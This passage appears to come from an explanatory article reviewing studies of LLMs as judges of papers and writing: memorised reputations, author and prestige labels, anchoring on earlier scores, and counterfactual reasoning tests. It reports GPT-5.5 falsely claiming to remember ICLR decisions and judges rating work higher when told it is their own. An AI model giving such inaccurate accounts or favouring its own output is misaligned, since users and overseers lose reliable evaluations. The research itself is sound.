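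Opus 5.5 claimed to recognize the paper in 14 reviews and accepted 5 of those papers, exactly as many as Guo's method predicts. This match is only weak evidence that Opus 5.5 doesn't favor familiar papers. The prediction depends entirely on three talks that Opus 5.5 accepted without claiming to recognize them, because it accepted none of the other papers in the comparison group. But Opus 5.5 had recognized all eight talks in the sample when it saw only the titles. The comparison group for the talks therefore consisted of papers it had also recognized, so a bonus for familiar papers would not have shown up.

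Opus 5.5's verdicts also match ICLR's choice of talks suspiciously well, since it accepted 7 of the 8 talks and only 1 of the other 31 papers. It may be very good at judging papers, or it may remember which ones ICLR chose for talks. It accepted 5 of 12 award-winning papers that it did not recognize. We would expect a lower rate like this if memory had helped with the talks, but the samples are very small and most of the award-winning papers came from other conferences.

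One way to check whether Opus 5.5 favors papers it remembers is to compare it with a model that doesn't remember them. Opus 5.5 recognized the titles of 18 papers that Opus 4.6 showed no sign of knowing. Opus 5.5 accepted 3 of them, and Opus 4.6 accepted 8. This is only weak evidence against such favoritism, because Opus 5.5 is much stricter than Opus 4.6 in general. Both models accepted 3 of the 4 papers in this group that were presented as talks, which suggests that something in the text of those papers marks them as strong.

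Konan and colleagues ran a more direct test on GPT-5.5. They asked it about each of 200 ICLR papers in five ways, such as giving only the title or quoting the first sentence after the abstract, and counted a paper as recognized if the model ever claimed to remember the decision. When given the papers to read, GPT-5.5 had correctly predicted the decisions for 58% of the recognized papers and 65% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. For ICLR 2025, the only year whose decisions fell before its training cutoff, the figures were 57% and 70%.

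GPT-5.5 also falsely claims to remember decisions. The ICLR 2026 decisions were made after the model's cutoff, but it claimed to remember them for 7% of the papers when given only the title, and for 25% when shown the first sentence after the abstract. The "recognized" group therefore includes papers falsely reported as remembered, which would hide part of any real effect.

Another result from the same study is harder to explain by recall. Every model that Konan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 included, was close to chance on papers with middling reviewer scores. Decisions on these papers are hard to infer from the text, since the reviewers were undecided, but a model that had memorized the decisions would get them right as often as any others.

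### Award papers that the models didn't recognize

If models repeated reputations, they should give award-winning papers high scores. Guo compared the award-winning papers that each model did not recognize with 24 ordinary submissions to ICLR 2027. The models rated each paper and estimated its percentile among all submissions, where 100 is the strongest.

| Model | Unrecognized award papers | Rated 1 or 2 | Median percentile, award papers | Median percentile, ordinary submissions |
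|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 16 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 | 6 | 77 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 7 | 51 | 45 |

The two GPT models' ratings are not very informative by themselves, because these models also gave 23 of the 24 ordinary submissions a 2. The models' percentiles are more informative, and they were no higher for the award papers than for the ordinary ones.

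The GPT models may miss what makes these papers good. Gemini 4 Argon placed the award papers far above ordinary submissions without recognizing them, so something in the text distinguishes them, and the GPT models hardly respond to it. The GPT models also did only moderately well on the decided ICLR papers. Across random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the accepted paper the higher percentile 66% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 72%, compared with 92% for Argon.

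But award committees may also favor things other than merit, such as a fashionable topic or a surprising claim, and Argon may have learned to favor them too. Luck also affects who wins. Konan and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in which two committees judged the same submissions. Each time, the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted. Choosing a handful of winners from the accepted papers probably depends even more on luck. Leaving out the recognized papers also removes the most famous winners, so the remaining winners may be weaker or less striking.

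One example from Guo shows how hard it is to decide between these explanations. All four models in the table identified the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section of a paper that had won an award at ICML 2026. They gave the paper ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 2, differing on how much the flaw matters. The award committee either overlooked it or didn't mind. Here too, only later facts such as failed replications could show who is right more often.

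### The same papers, a later version

The largest effect in Guo's audit is the difference between model releases, which has nothing to do with recognition. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62% of 183 randomly drawn submissions to ICLR 2027. Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10% of the same papers. The verdict changed from accept to reject for 95 papers and from reject to accept for none. Acceptance also fell between Google's models, from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers. Repeating the reviews with the same model on about two dozen papers changed at most five verdicts.

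A stable reputation in the training text can't explain this, because a paper's reputation doesn't fall when Anthropic releases a new model. The newer model's more recent training text, which might include criticism of these papers, is also an unlikely explanation. Most of the submissions had only just appeared, and Opus 5.5 recognized 2 of 30 ICLR 2027 titles in the recall probe. The gap was similar for submissions that first appeared online between April and June 2026 (44 points) and those that appeared from July on (53 points).

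The simple formula for a verdict needs another term to describe the change:

v = c + a·m + b·r + noise

Here c is the model's general leniency. A lower c lowers every verdict without changing the order of the papers. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 ordered 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 between their percentiles, even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. But two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or more on another set of papers, so the order also changed somewhat between versions.

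To find the source of the change, Guo removed the scores from the written critiques and had each version rate the other's critiques as well as its own. The later version's critiques alone lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Because a harsher tone could explain part of the drop, Guo had a model rewrite the Opus critiques in neutral language that kept all the technical content. The drop was still 24 points.

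The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 from Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If that check is roughly right, Opus 5.5 finds many more real faults than Opus 4.6. Almost nobody had discussed these papers when Opus 5.5 was trained, so it must be getting the faults from the papers themselves.

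The shift also suggests that the models aren't simply predicting what a typical reviewer would say, although the prompt told them to be calibrated like one. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of the 24 ordinary submissions. When one variant of the prompt stated that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers and asked for ratings to match, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the submissions and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Models that were mainly imitating reviewers should have come closer to the human rate. They could still be predicting which papers reviewers will prefer, since a model can rank papers accurately while rating them all too high or too low.

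### Papers whose fate was still open

The ICLR 2027 reviews became public on November 5, 2026, too late for these models to have seen them in training, so any agreement with the reviewers can't come from remembering the reviews. The models' percentiles agreed with the reviewers fairly well. On 99 submissions, Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. On 119 submissions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had correlations of 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the third reviewer. The advantage over a single reviewer is uncertain, because its 95% interval just includes zero for all three models.

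Familiarity doesn't seem to have helped the older submissions either. Among 1,000 randomly drawn submissions, both GPT models ranked papers that first appeared in July 2026 or later about 5 percentile points higher than earlier papers with similar human ratings. If the models favored papers that might have been in their training data, they should have ranked the earlier ones higher. Perhaps new work looks more original to a model whose training data ends before the work appeared.

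Guo has also registered time-stamped plans for tests against the final decisions and will report the results after December 16. The tests include whether a model's percentile predicts acceptance as well as a single human reviewer's initial score does, whether it adds anything to the average human score, and whether Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 rank the papers equally well despite their different leniency. The models can't rely on memory of the decisions in any of these tests. But a good result still wouldn't show whether a model was assessing the papers or predicting what committees would decide.

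Publication outcomes are already known for some finance papers presented after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had the model referee papers from the 2024 meetings of the American Finance Association and the finance program of the National Bureau of Economic Research. It refereed each paper four times, and they averaged the scores. Their three-sentence prompt asked for an overall score and separate scores for originality, significance, correctness and exposition. Of the 276 papers they checked, only 18 (6.5%) appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years.

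Papers that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher overall were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be published, an increase equal to 44% of the base rate. A standard deviation was only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, because GPT-4o scored nearly every paper around 82. The regression adjusts for paper length, the number of authors and their standing.

Among the separate scores, correctness and exposition each predicted publication, with a score one standard deviation higher going with about twice the odds. Higher scores for originality and significance went with slightly lower odds, but the differences were well within chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can tell whether a paper is right and clearly written, but not whether it matters. They also gave GPT-4o a published guide for referees that stresses importance. The originality and significance scores still did not predict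 publication, and the overall score no longer did.

The contrast is less certain than it sounds because the study had only 18 published papers. Based on the reported statistics, the 95% range for the odds ratio is about 1 to 4 for correctness and about 0.6 to 1.4 for originality, so the two ranges overlap. When Lu and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-5, a higher significance score went with about 1.5 times the odds. This association was not statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out a real one.

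Lu and colleagues have strong evidence against memory of the outcomes. When asked about each paper's publication status, GPT-4o said it did not know for 96% of the papers when given the title, and for 90% when also given the authors. It occasionally claimed that a paper had been published, but did so more often for papers that remained unpublished. When Lu and colleagues added these claims and their interaction with the score to the regression, much as Gao and colleagues do with Lookahead Propensity, the result barely changed.

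This rules out memory of the decision better than it rules out the influence of a paper's reputation. Finance papers often circulate for a year or more before a conference, so people may have discussed some of them before October 2023, and GPT-4o also saw the authors' names and affiliations. But GPT-4o did best on the qualities that a reader can check in the paper itself. A model that repeated earlier discussion would probably do best on significance, because people write about a paper's importance far more often than about whether its standard errors are right.

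The correctness result could simply be due to GPT-4o giving higher scores to papers that look finished. A paper that has already been through a round of journal review tends to be more polished and complete, and is also closer to publication. Paper length was the strongest simple predictor of acceptance in Konan and colleagues' ICLR data. Lu and colleagues adjust for length, but not for how far along a paper was.

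### Comparisons with experts and citations

Some studies compare models directly with paid experts. The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of economics and social science papers. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro rate 45 of these papers on the same criteria the experts had used. The model's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average, or 0.44 after correcting for averages being less noisy than single ratings. The correlation between two experts was 0.43, so by this measure the model was about as good as another expert.

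The results by criterion are less reassuring. On how much a paper advances knowledge, GPT-5 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.46, while two experts' scores correlated with each other at only 0.18. On relevance to global priorities, the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. The model's figures lack the correction, so the comparison makes it look somewhat better than it should. Even so, GPT-5 Pro did relatively well on the kind of judgment for which Lu and colleagues found GPT-4o's scores for the finance papers uninformative. The difference may arise because the studies use different models and outcomes. It may also come from memory, since many of the papers had been public for years and The Unjournal publishes its evaluations. The prompt told GPT-5 Pro to ignore what it knew about the authors or the publication history, but models don't reliably follow such instructions.

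Klotzbücher and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination. An earlier project page, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, describes a plan to test models on papers whose evaluations are not yet public. If the correlation on advancing knowledge falls sharply for those papers, memory probably explains much of the present result.

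Citations are another measure to compare a model's scores against, though they partly reflect reputation. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini score ICLR 2025 papers from their titles and abstracts. OpenAI had released the model before the conference reviewed the papers, so it had little reception to remember. For 126 papers, the human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.57 with later citations. The model's correlation was 0.24 when it rated papers one at a time, 0.31 when it compared them in pairs and 0.38 when it scored five together.

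Huang and Zhou then tested whether the model's scores predict citations beyond what the human scores predict. For single ratings, the correlation fell to 0.09 after they adjusted for the human scores, which is indistinguishable from zero. This would happen if the model mostly predicts reviewers' opinions, or if it detects the same merits as the reviewers but less accurately. Scoring five papers together was the exception, with a correlation of 0.30 after the adjustment. These scores agreed only weakly with the reviewers' scores, so they seem to reflect something that the reviewers missed or didn't care about, which might be merit or a topic that was about to become popular.

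Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, compared three models' scores with ratings that colleagues in a university department had given 58 of one another's journal articles. The ratings had never been public, so the models could not have remembered them. The models' scores correlated moderately with the ratings, whether the models read the full article or only its title and abstract.

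Langfeldt and colleagues call this ability guessing rather than evaluation. The model's verdict depends on the paper, but only on the abstract, where the authors describe their own work. A model that judges this way can't distinguish a sound study from one that has the same abstract but whose experiments don't support its claims.

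## Does the verdict change when only the name on the work changes?

Guo removed the authors' names before asking models to review papers. In everyday use, a model is often given a name, a journal or a university along with the text, any of which may have a reputation. A label swap tests how much that information changes the verdict.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model rates an essay higher when the prompt says a famous economist wrote it. The researcher keeps the essay the same and, for each request, randomly names either the economist or a first-year student as the author. Each request is a separate conversation, so the model can't recognize the essay from an earlier one. Scores vary between runs, so the researcher repeats this many times and compares the average scores for the two names to measure the effect of the name. If the model has to choose between two essays, the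 researcher also varies which one comes first, because judges often favor a position.

In the earlier formula for a verdict, the reputation r now has two sources: what the model remembers about this particular text (R) and what the label brings (L). With a separate weight for each,

v = c + a·m + b₁·R + b₂·L + noise

and the average difference between the two versions is

v(economist) − v(student) = b₂·(L(economist) − L(student))

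Comparing the verdicts on the same text under two names cancels everything that depends on the text alone, including R. The swap measures how much a reputation that the prompt supplies or brings to mind changes the model's verdict. It can't detect an opinion that the text triggers without the name. A model that gives the opening of *Beloved* a 10 because it is reproducing praise for the book might also give it a 10 under a student's name, and the swap would show no effect.

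### Human and machine authors

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage in the same style, and 556 people and 13 models chose which version matched the style better. One group saw no authorship labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw reversed labels.

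| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Effect of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

All 13 models showed a larger effect than the people did on average. Deference to a famous writer doesn't seem to explain this. The original labels named Queneau, but the effect was about as large with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and even when the labels set "an award-winning AI" against "a human". The models seem to have applied a general prejudice against machine writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that they could have picked it up from the many people who disparage such writing, and from training on human preferences, but their experiment doesn't test where it came from.

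The percentages make the effect look larger than it would on a rating scale. Without labels the models were evenly split, and a small bias can reverse a close choice. If a model would score two passages 7.0 and 7.1, a label that adds 0.2 points to the lower score reverses its choice. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages that all 14 had written, comparing each passage with Queneau's version. Reversing the labels changed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons.

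One of the styles is a lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone can check whether a version follows the rule. The published translation of Queneau's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The models chose the faulty version in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were correct, and in 23 of 36 when the label said that a human had written it. Among people, the same change lowered the share from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. The samples are small, but the models apparently relied on the label for a question that counting letters would have settled.

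People aren't always less biased than models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues bias people's judgments of fallacies more than models' judgments. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which people and LLM judges both trusted the same content more when its label named a human author.

### The same file under six names

Haverals and Martin ran their first experiment in 2025, on models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which are much newer. The models scored the writing in four of Popov's own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. No one had discussed these texts, so they had no reputation for the models to recall. Only the filename changed, and it was either "Document" or "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude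 or Gemini. Each model scored each text 152 times under each filename, for 10,944 scores in all.

The average effects were small. Compared with Sergey's name or no name, an AI model's name lowered the score by 0.09 points when GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge and by 0.20 when Gemini 4 Argon was, and raised it by 0.12 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. Popov included the name Chen because *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had found that four models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to Chinese people. Two of the judges scored Popov's texts about 0.05 points lower under Chen's name than under Sergey's, and the third scored them the same.

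The effects on single texts were much larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, but it scored an excerpt from a planned popular book 0.56 points lower. Gemini 4 Argon scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name than under Sergey's, but it scored the book excerpt 0.35 points lower. Since all the scores lay between 2.5 and 6.8, shifts of this size could easily change a ranking. The b₂·L term in the formula varies from text to text, and averaging over texts can hide most of its effect.

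Four texts are too few to say how common this is, so Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by models from the three companies. All three judges scored files with an AI model's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a person's name. For the GPT and Gemini judges, about 63% of the variance due to labels came from effects that were the same across texts. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the figure was 18%, so its average label effect misses most of what labels do to its scores.

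The effect of a name also depends on how the judge receives the file. In the main experiment, Popov had to put the filename into the prompt as text, and Claude's name raised the exam answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up through Anthropic's own tools, the name made no difference when the text was again part of the prompt (5.57 and 5.58). When Popov uploaded the file instead, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. A label effect measured in one setup may not carry over to another.

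### A judge's own work

LLM judges often rate their own output higher than other models do. This could be because they recognize or like their own style, because their output really is better, or because the prompt tells them whose it is. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 prewritten one-sentence story elements, 30 times, and then judged their own and one another's selections without writing any stories. The analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two neighboring scores. When no labels showed who had made each selection, the remaining judges showed no preference for their own.

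Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one another model's, and showed the judge each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, while the true source made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own and lower when they were labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease. In a repeat with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

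A study of medical answers suggests the opposite. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. With the models' names hidden, the models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. For 200 of the questions, the models also ranked the answers with names shown, and this advantage fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15.

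This is compatible with the result for story elements. Medical answers have a style, and if a judge already favors its own style, seeing its name may raise the score only slightly. Popov's results on 90 texts fit this explanation. Gemini 4 Argon scored unlabeled texts from its own family 0.55 points higher than expected, while putting its family's name on them instead of a rival's added only 0.16. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 0.34 and 0.02.

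The medical study can also miss some label effects. Its measure compares each judge with the other judges, so if the name Claude Opus 5 raised that model's answers in every judge's ranking, the shift would cancel out. The study also always used the correct names, and giving an answer the wrong name would show more directly whether the judges respond to the name or the text.

### Journals, citations and universities

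*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of academic reputation. Eight models received a research question and ten computer science papers, and had to recommend the paper that best addressed the question. They saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and citation indexes. Jinadu and colleagues then swapped everything but the titles and abstracts between prestigious and obscure papers, and asked again.

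The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases overall, ranging from 22.4% for OpenAI's gpt-5.4 to 63.2% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these changes may be noise, because models can answer an identical prompt differently and the study doesn't control for this. The share of recommendations going to the prestigious papers is better evidence, because noise alone wouldn't lower it. These papers made up 30% of the candidates but received 52.1% of the recommendations when shown with their own records. With the obscure papers' records, they received 32.5%, so most of their advantage came from the records.

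Giving middling papers a stronger record had a much smaller effect, raising their share of the recommendations only from 20.8% to 22.8%. The strongest instruction to ignore prestige reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%, but a milder one seemed to make the three leading commercial models slightly more sensitive to the records.

Results for peer review are mixed. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that revealing who wrote a manuscript cut an LLM reviewer's recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the usual rate, and that the prestige of the authors' institutions mattered most. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no such effect. Two open-weight models reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 papers with no affiliations, with famous ones, or with invented ones that sounded like small colleges. One model's average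 scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and the other's were just as close together.

That result may not show impartiality, because the same two models gave almost identical scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and to papers they had clearly accepted. They also missed most of the errors that Alharbi had inserted. A judge that gives everything a 7 will pass any label swap, because its a and b₂ are both close to zero. A label swap test therefore also needs a check that the judge's scores depend on the quality of the work.

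### Earlier scores and other people's views

A prompt can also contain someone else's explicit verdict. In automated pipelines, a model often judges a revised text with the previous draft's score still in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the prompt presented the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, chosen at random from below the passing mark of 4.

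Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this version. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when given an earlier score. It made little difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so GPT-4.1 seems to have lowered its score mainly because the text had failed before. On a summary, however, a higher earlier score did go with a higher new one.

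Seeing a wrong label also made GPT-4.1 less likely to correct it. When GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 marketing messages that a company's classifier had mislabeled, it corrected 21.6% of the errors without seeing the old label and 11.3% when it saw it. On 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning to disregard earlier results prevented this loss, but it didn't reduce the effect in a separate test on numerical scores.

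In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had models answer factual questions and revise their answers after reading the views of six invented people. Judges then rated the same revised answer with and without those views in the prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, adding the views raised Mistral-7B's ratings when all six people were right and lowered them when all six were wrong. It had the opposite effect on four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, and almost no effect on a sixth.

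The opposite pattern might be a contrast effect, since a decent answer looks better next to six wrong ones. When Guerra and colleagues analyzed the judges' ratings, they didn't account for whether the rated answer agreed with the six people, so we can't tell from this result whether any judge followed the majority. They cite more direct evidence from Hwang and colleagues, who found that majority opinions and other persuasive cues can raise judges' scores for incorrect solutions to math problems.

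### When a name is good evidence

One might object that a judge can reasonably use a name, since papers at selective conferences are better on average than papers that no conference accepted. A judge that ignores this discards information. The experiments also mislead the judge, which has no way to detect that the researcher chose the label at random.

How much weight a label deserves depends on how well the judge can assess the work directly. Suppose that papers from a selective venue have an average merit of 7 and other papers 5, and that merit varies around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The judge reads a paper and forms an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of s. If both are normally distributed, the best combined estimate is

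w·(estimate from reading) + (1 − w)·(average for the venue), with w = 1/(1 + s²)

Changing the venue should then move the verdict by 2·(1 − w). That is 1 point with s = 1, when the uncertainty in reading a paper equals the spread among papers, and 0.08 points with s = 0.2. So a careful reader should hardly react to the venue when the text is easy to check.

Some of the evidence fits this rule. An earlier score shifted the judges' ratings least on code review, by 0.05 points on average compared with about 0.3 on the other tasks, perhaps because faults in code are easier to verify. The lipogram may fit too, because people can look for the letter "e", but language models process text in chunks of several letters and often fail at spelling tasks, which made the text hard for them to check. Guerra and colleagues found that their judges rated right answers 1.6 points higher than wrong ones on a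 5-point scale, and 3.3 points higher when the prompt included the correct answer. The rule predicts that other people's views would matter less when the correct answer is included, but they didn't test this.

Other results don't fit this explanation. In the study with story elements, the judges themselves had scored the paired selections as equally good, so knowing whose selection it was gave them no information about quality. It's also hard to see how Claude's name could be good evidence for an exam answer and bad evidence for a book excerpt.

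The task also matters, because Popov asked only about the quality of the writing, and all the evidence for that is in the text. People also make the mistake of letting the name influence them. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Popov cites, referees found the same paper more clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. A name might still help an unreliable reader guess better. But someone who asks for a judgment of the text usually knows the author already and can take the name into account, so if the judge has done so too, the author's reputation is counted twice.

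A model recommending papers can tell from an abstract whether a paper addresses a question, but not whether its experiments are sound, and a selective venue is some evidence that they are. Jinadu and colleagues count the changed recommendations as bias because the prompt asked for the most relevant paper and the user wouldn't know that prestige had decided the choice. They wouldn't count the changes as bias if the user had asked for highly cited work.

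## Does the verdict change when the substance changes?

The reverse of a label swap is to change a work's substance while keeping the work recognizable. A model that assesses the work itself should then change its verdict. Researchers first developed this method for reasoning tasks, where the altered problem has a definite answer.

### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked whether language models had learned to add in general or only in base 10, which most text uses. In base 10, a column carries over when it reaches ten. In base 9, it carries over at nine. In an example from *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, 7 + 2 leaves 0 in the right-hand column and carries 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 does the same in the next column. The procedure is otherwise the same in both bases, but remembering that 27 + 62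 is 89 doesn't help in base 9.

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of background conditions w, which they call a world:

y = f_w(x)

For addition, x is the pair of numbers, and w includes the base. The default world is the one most text takes for granted. A counterfactual world changes one of its conditions, but it needn't be exotic. For example, programmers use base 16 all the time. A model that has learned f in general should do about equally well in both worlds if the problems are equally hard.

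They built 11 such tasks. Besides adding numbers in other bases, models had to run and write programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, find the subject and verb in English sentences with a different word order, and decide what follows from premises that contradict common sense. The models also had to locate objects on a map with swapped compass directions, draw things upside down, finger chords on a retuned guitar, recall melodies in another key, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and play the card game SET with one rule changed.

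A model might fail these tasks because it overlooked or misunderstood the unusual condition. Each task therefore comes with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the condition. In the base-9 task, for example, a model that answers 30 when asked which number follows 28 has understood the instruction, since counting in base 10 would give 29.

GPT-4 usually passed the checks, but it and the other three models did consistently worse in the counterfactual worlds. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. All four models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but much rarer in text. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Still, most counterfactual scores were above chance, and models that did well in the default world tended to do well in the others. Wu and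 colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

### Unfamiliar or just harder?

These models date from early 2023, and their performance may also have dropped because the altered tasks were harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that a musician transposing a melody may take the extra step of recalling it in the usual key before converting it.

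The same problem was central to a dispute about analogies. Two groups of researchers had given GPT models letter puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet, and the models did much worse than with the normal one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) point out in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that these puzzles require counting positions in a list, which language models were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and then solved the puzzles about as well as people did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting, because they had told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could also reason at length. But it shows that a drop in performance on an altered task can have causes other than memorization.

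One way to rule out extra difficulty is to make the altered problem easier than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, does this with famous puzzles. An invented example is a farmer who has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for all of them. Models that solved the original puzzles, including models that write out their reasoning first, tended to fail on the trivial versions, and their errors suggested that they were recalling the originals. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, where the models often gave the stock solution even though it no longer fitted. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini often fell by more than 60% when a condition in a school-level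 problem changed slightly.

Newer models, at least small ones, still show the effect. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) altered a football database by swapping facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship. They asked models the same questions about the real and altered versions, with instructions to use only the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up one entry, which suggests it could read the altered tables. Its accuracy on the altered data was 10 points lower when it had to combine tables, and 19 points lower when it also had to do things like sort, count or compare. Extra difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because the steps are the same for both databases. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only 5 points on the hardest questions. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, and the prompt didn't ask for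 step-by-step reasoning, so the best current models may do considerably better.

If verdicts behave the same way, a model should be most likely to fall back on a work's reputation when the relevant evidence is scattered across many pages.

### A famous argument in four versions

To apply the method to a verdict, a researcher needs a change that clearly makes the work better or worse. Arguments are convenient because one word can decide whether the conclusion follows. In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give to famine relief. In simplified form, the argument is:

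1. Suffering and death from hunger are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything comparably important, they ought to do so.
3. By giving to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent suffering and death from hunger without giving up anything comparably important.
4. Therefore, people in rich countries ought to give to famine relief.

Now suppose premise 2 ends "it is admirable of them to do so". The conclusion no longer follows, because an act can be admirable without being a duty. The researcher asks the model to score how well the premises support the conclusion from 0 to 10, whether or not the premises are true.

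If the model gives the broken argument a 9, it may be repeating the common view that Singer's argument is valid. But it may also be unable to see the difference between "admirable" and "ought". To find out, the researcher writes an unfamiliar argument with the same structure, for instance that museum staff ought to run a dehumidifier at night because damp damages old maps, and breaks it in the same way. This table gives invented scores for four judges:

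| | Famous, intact | Famous, broken | Unfamiliar, intact | Unfamiliar, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the argument | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Repeats the usual verdict when it recognizes the argument | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Misses the flaw | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Only notices departures from the text it remembers | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

A test with only the two famous versions would not distinguish the judge that repeats the usual verdict from the one that misses the flaw. It would also make the last judge look like a careful reader, although that judge lowers the score only because the wording is wrong.

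Real models will probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model scores the famous versions 9 and 7 and the unfamiliar ones 8 and 3. In the earlier formula for a verdict, a is the weight on merit. If breaking the argument removes the same amount of merit Δ each time, then

drop = a·Δ

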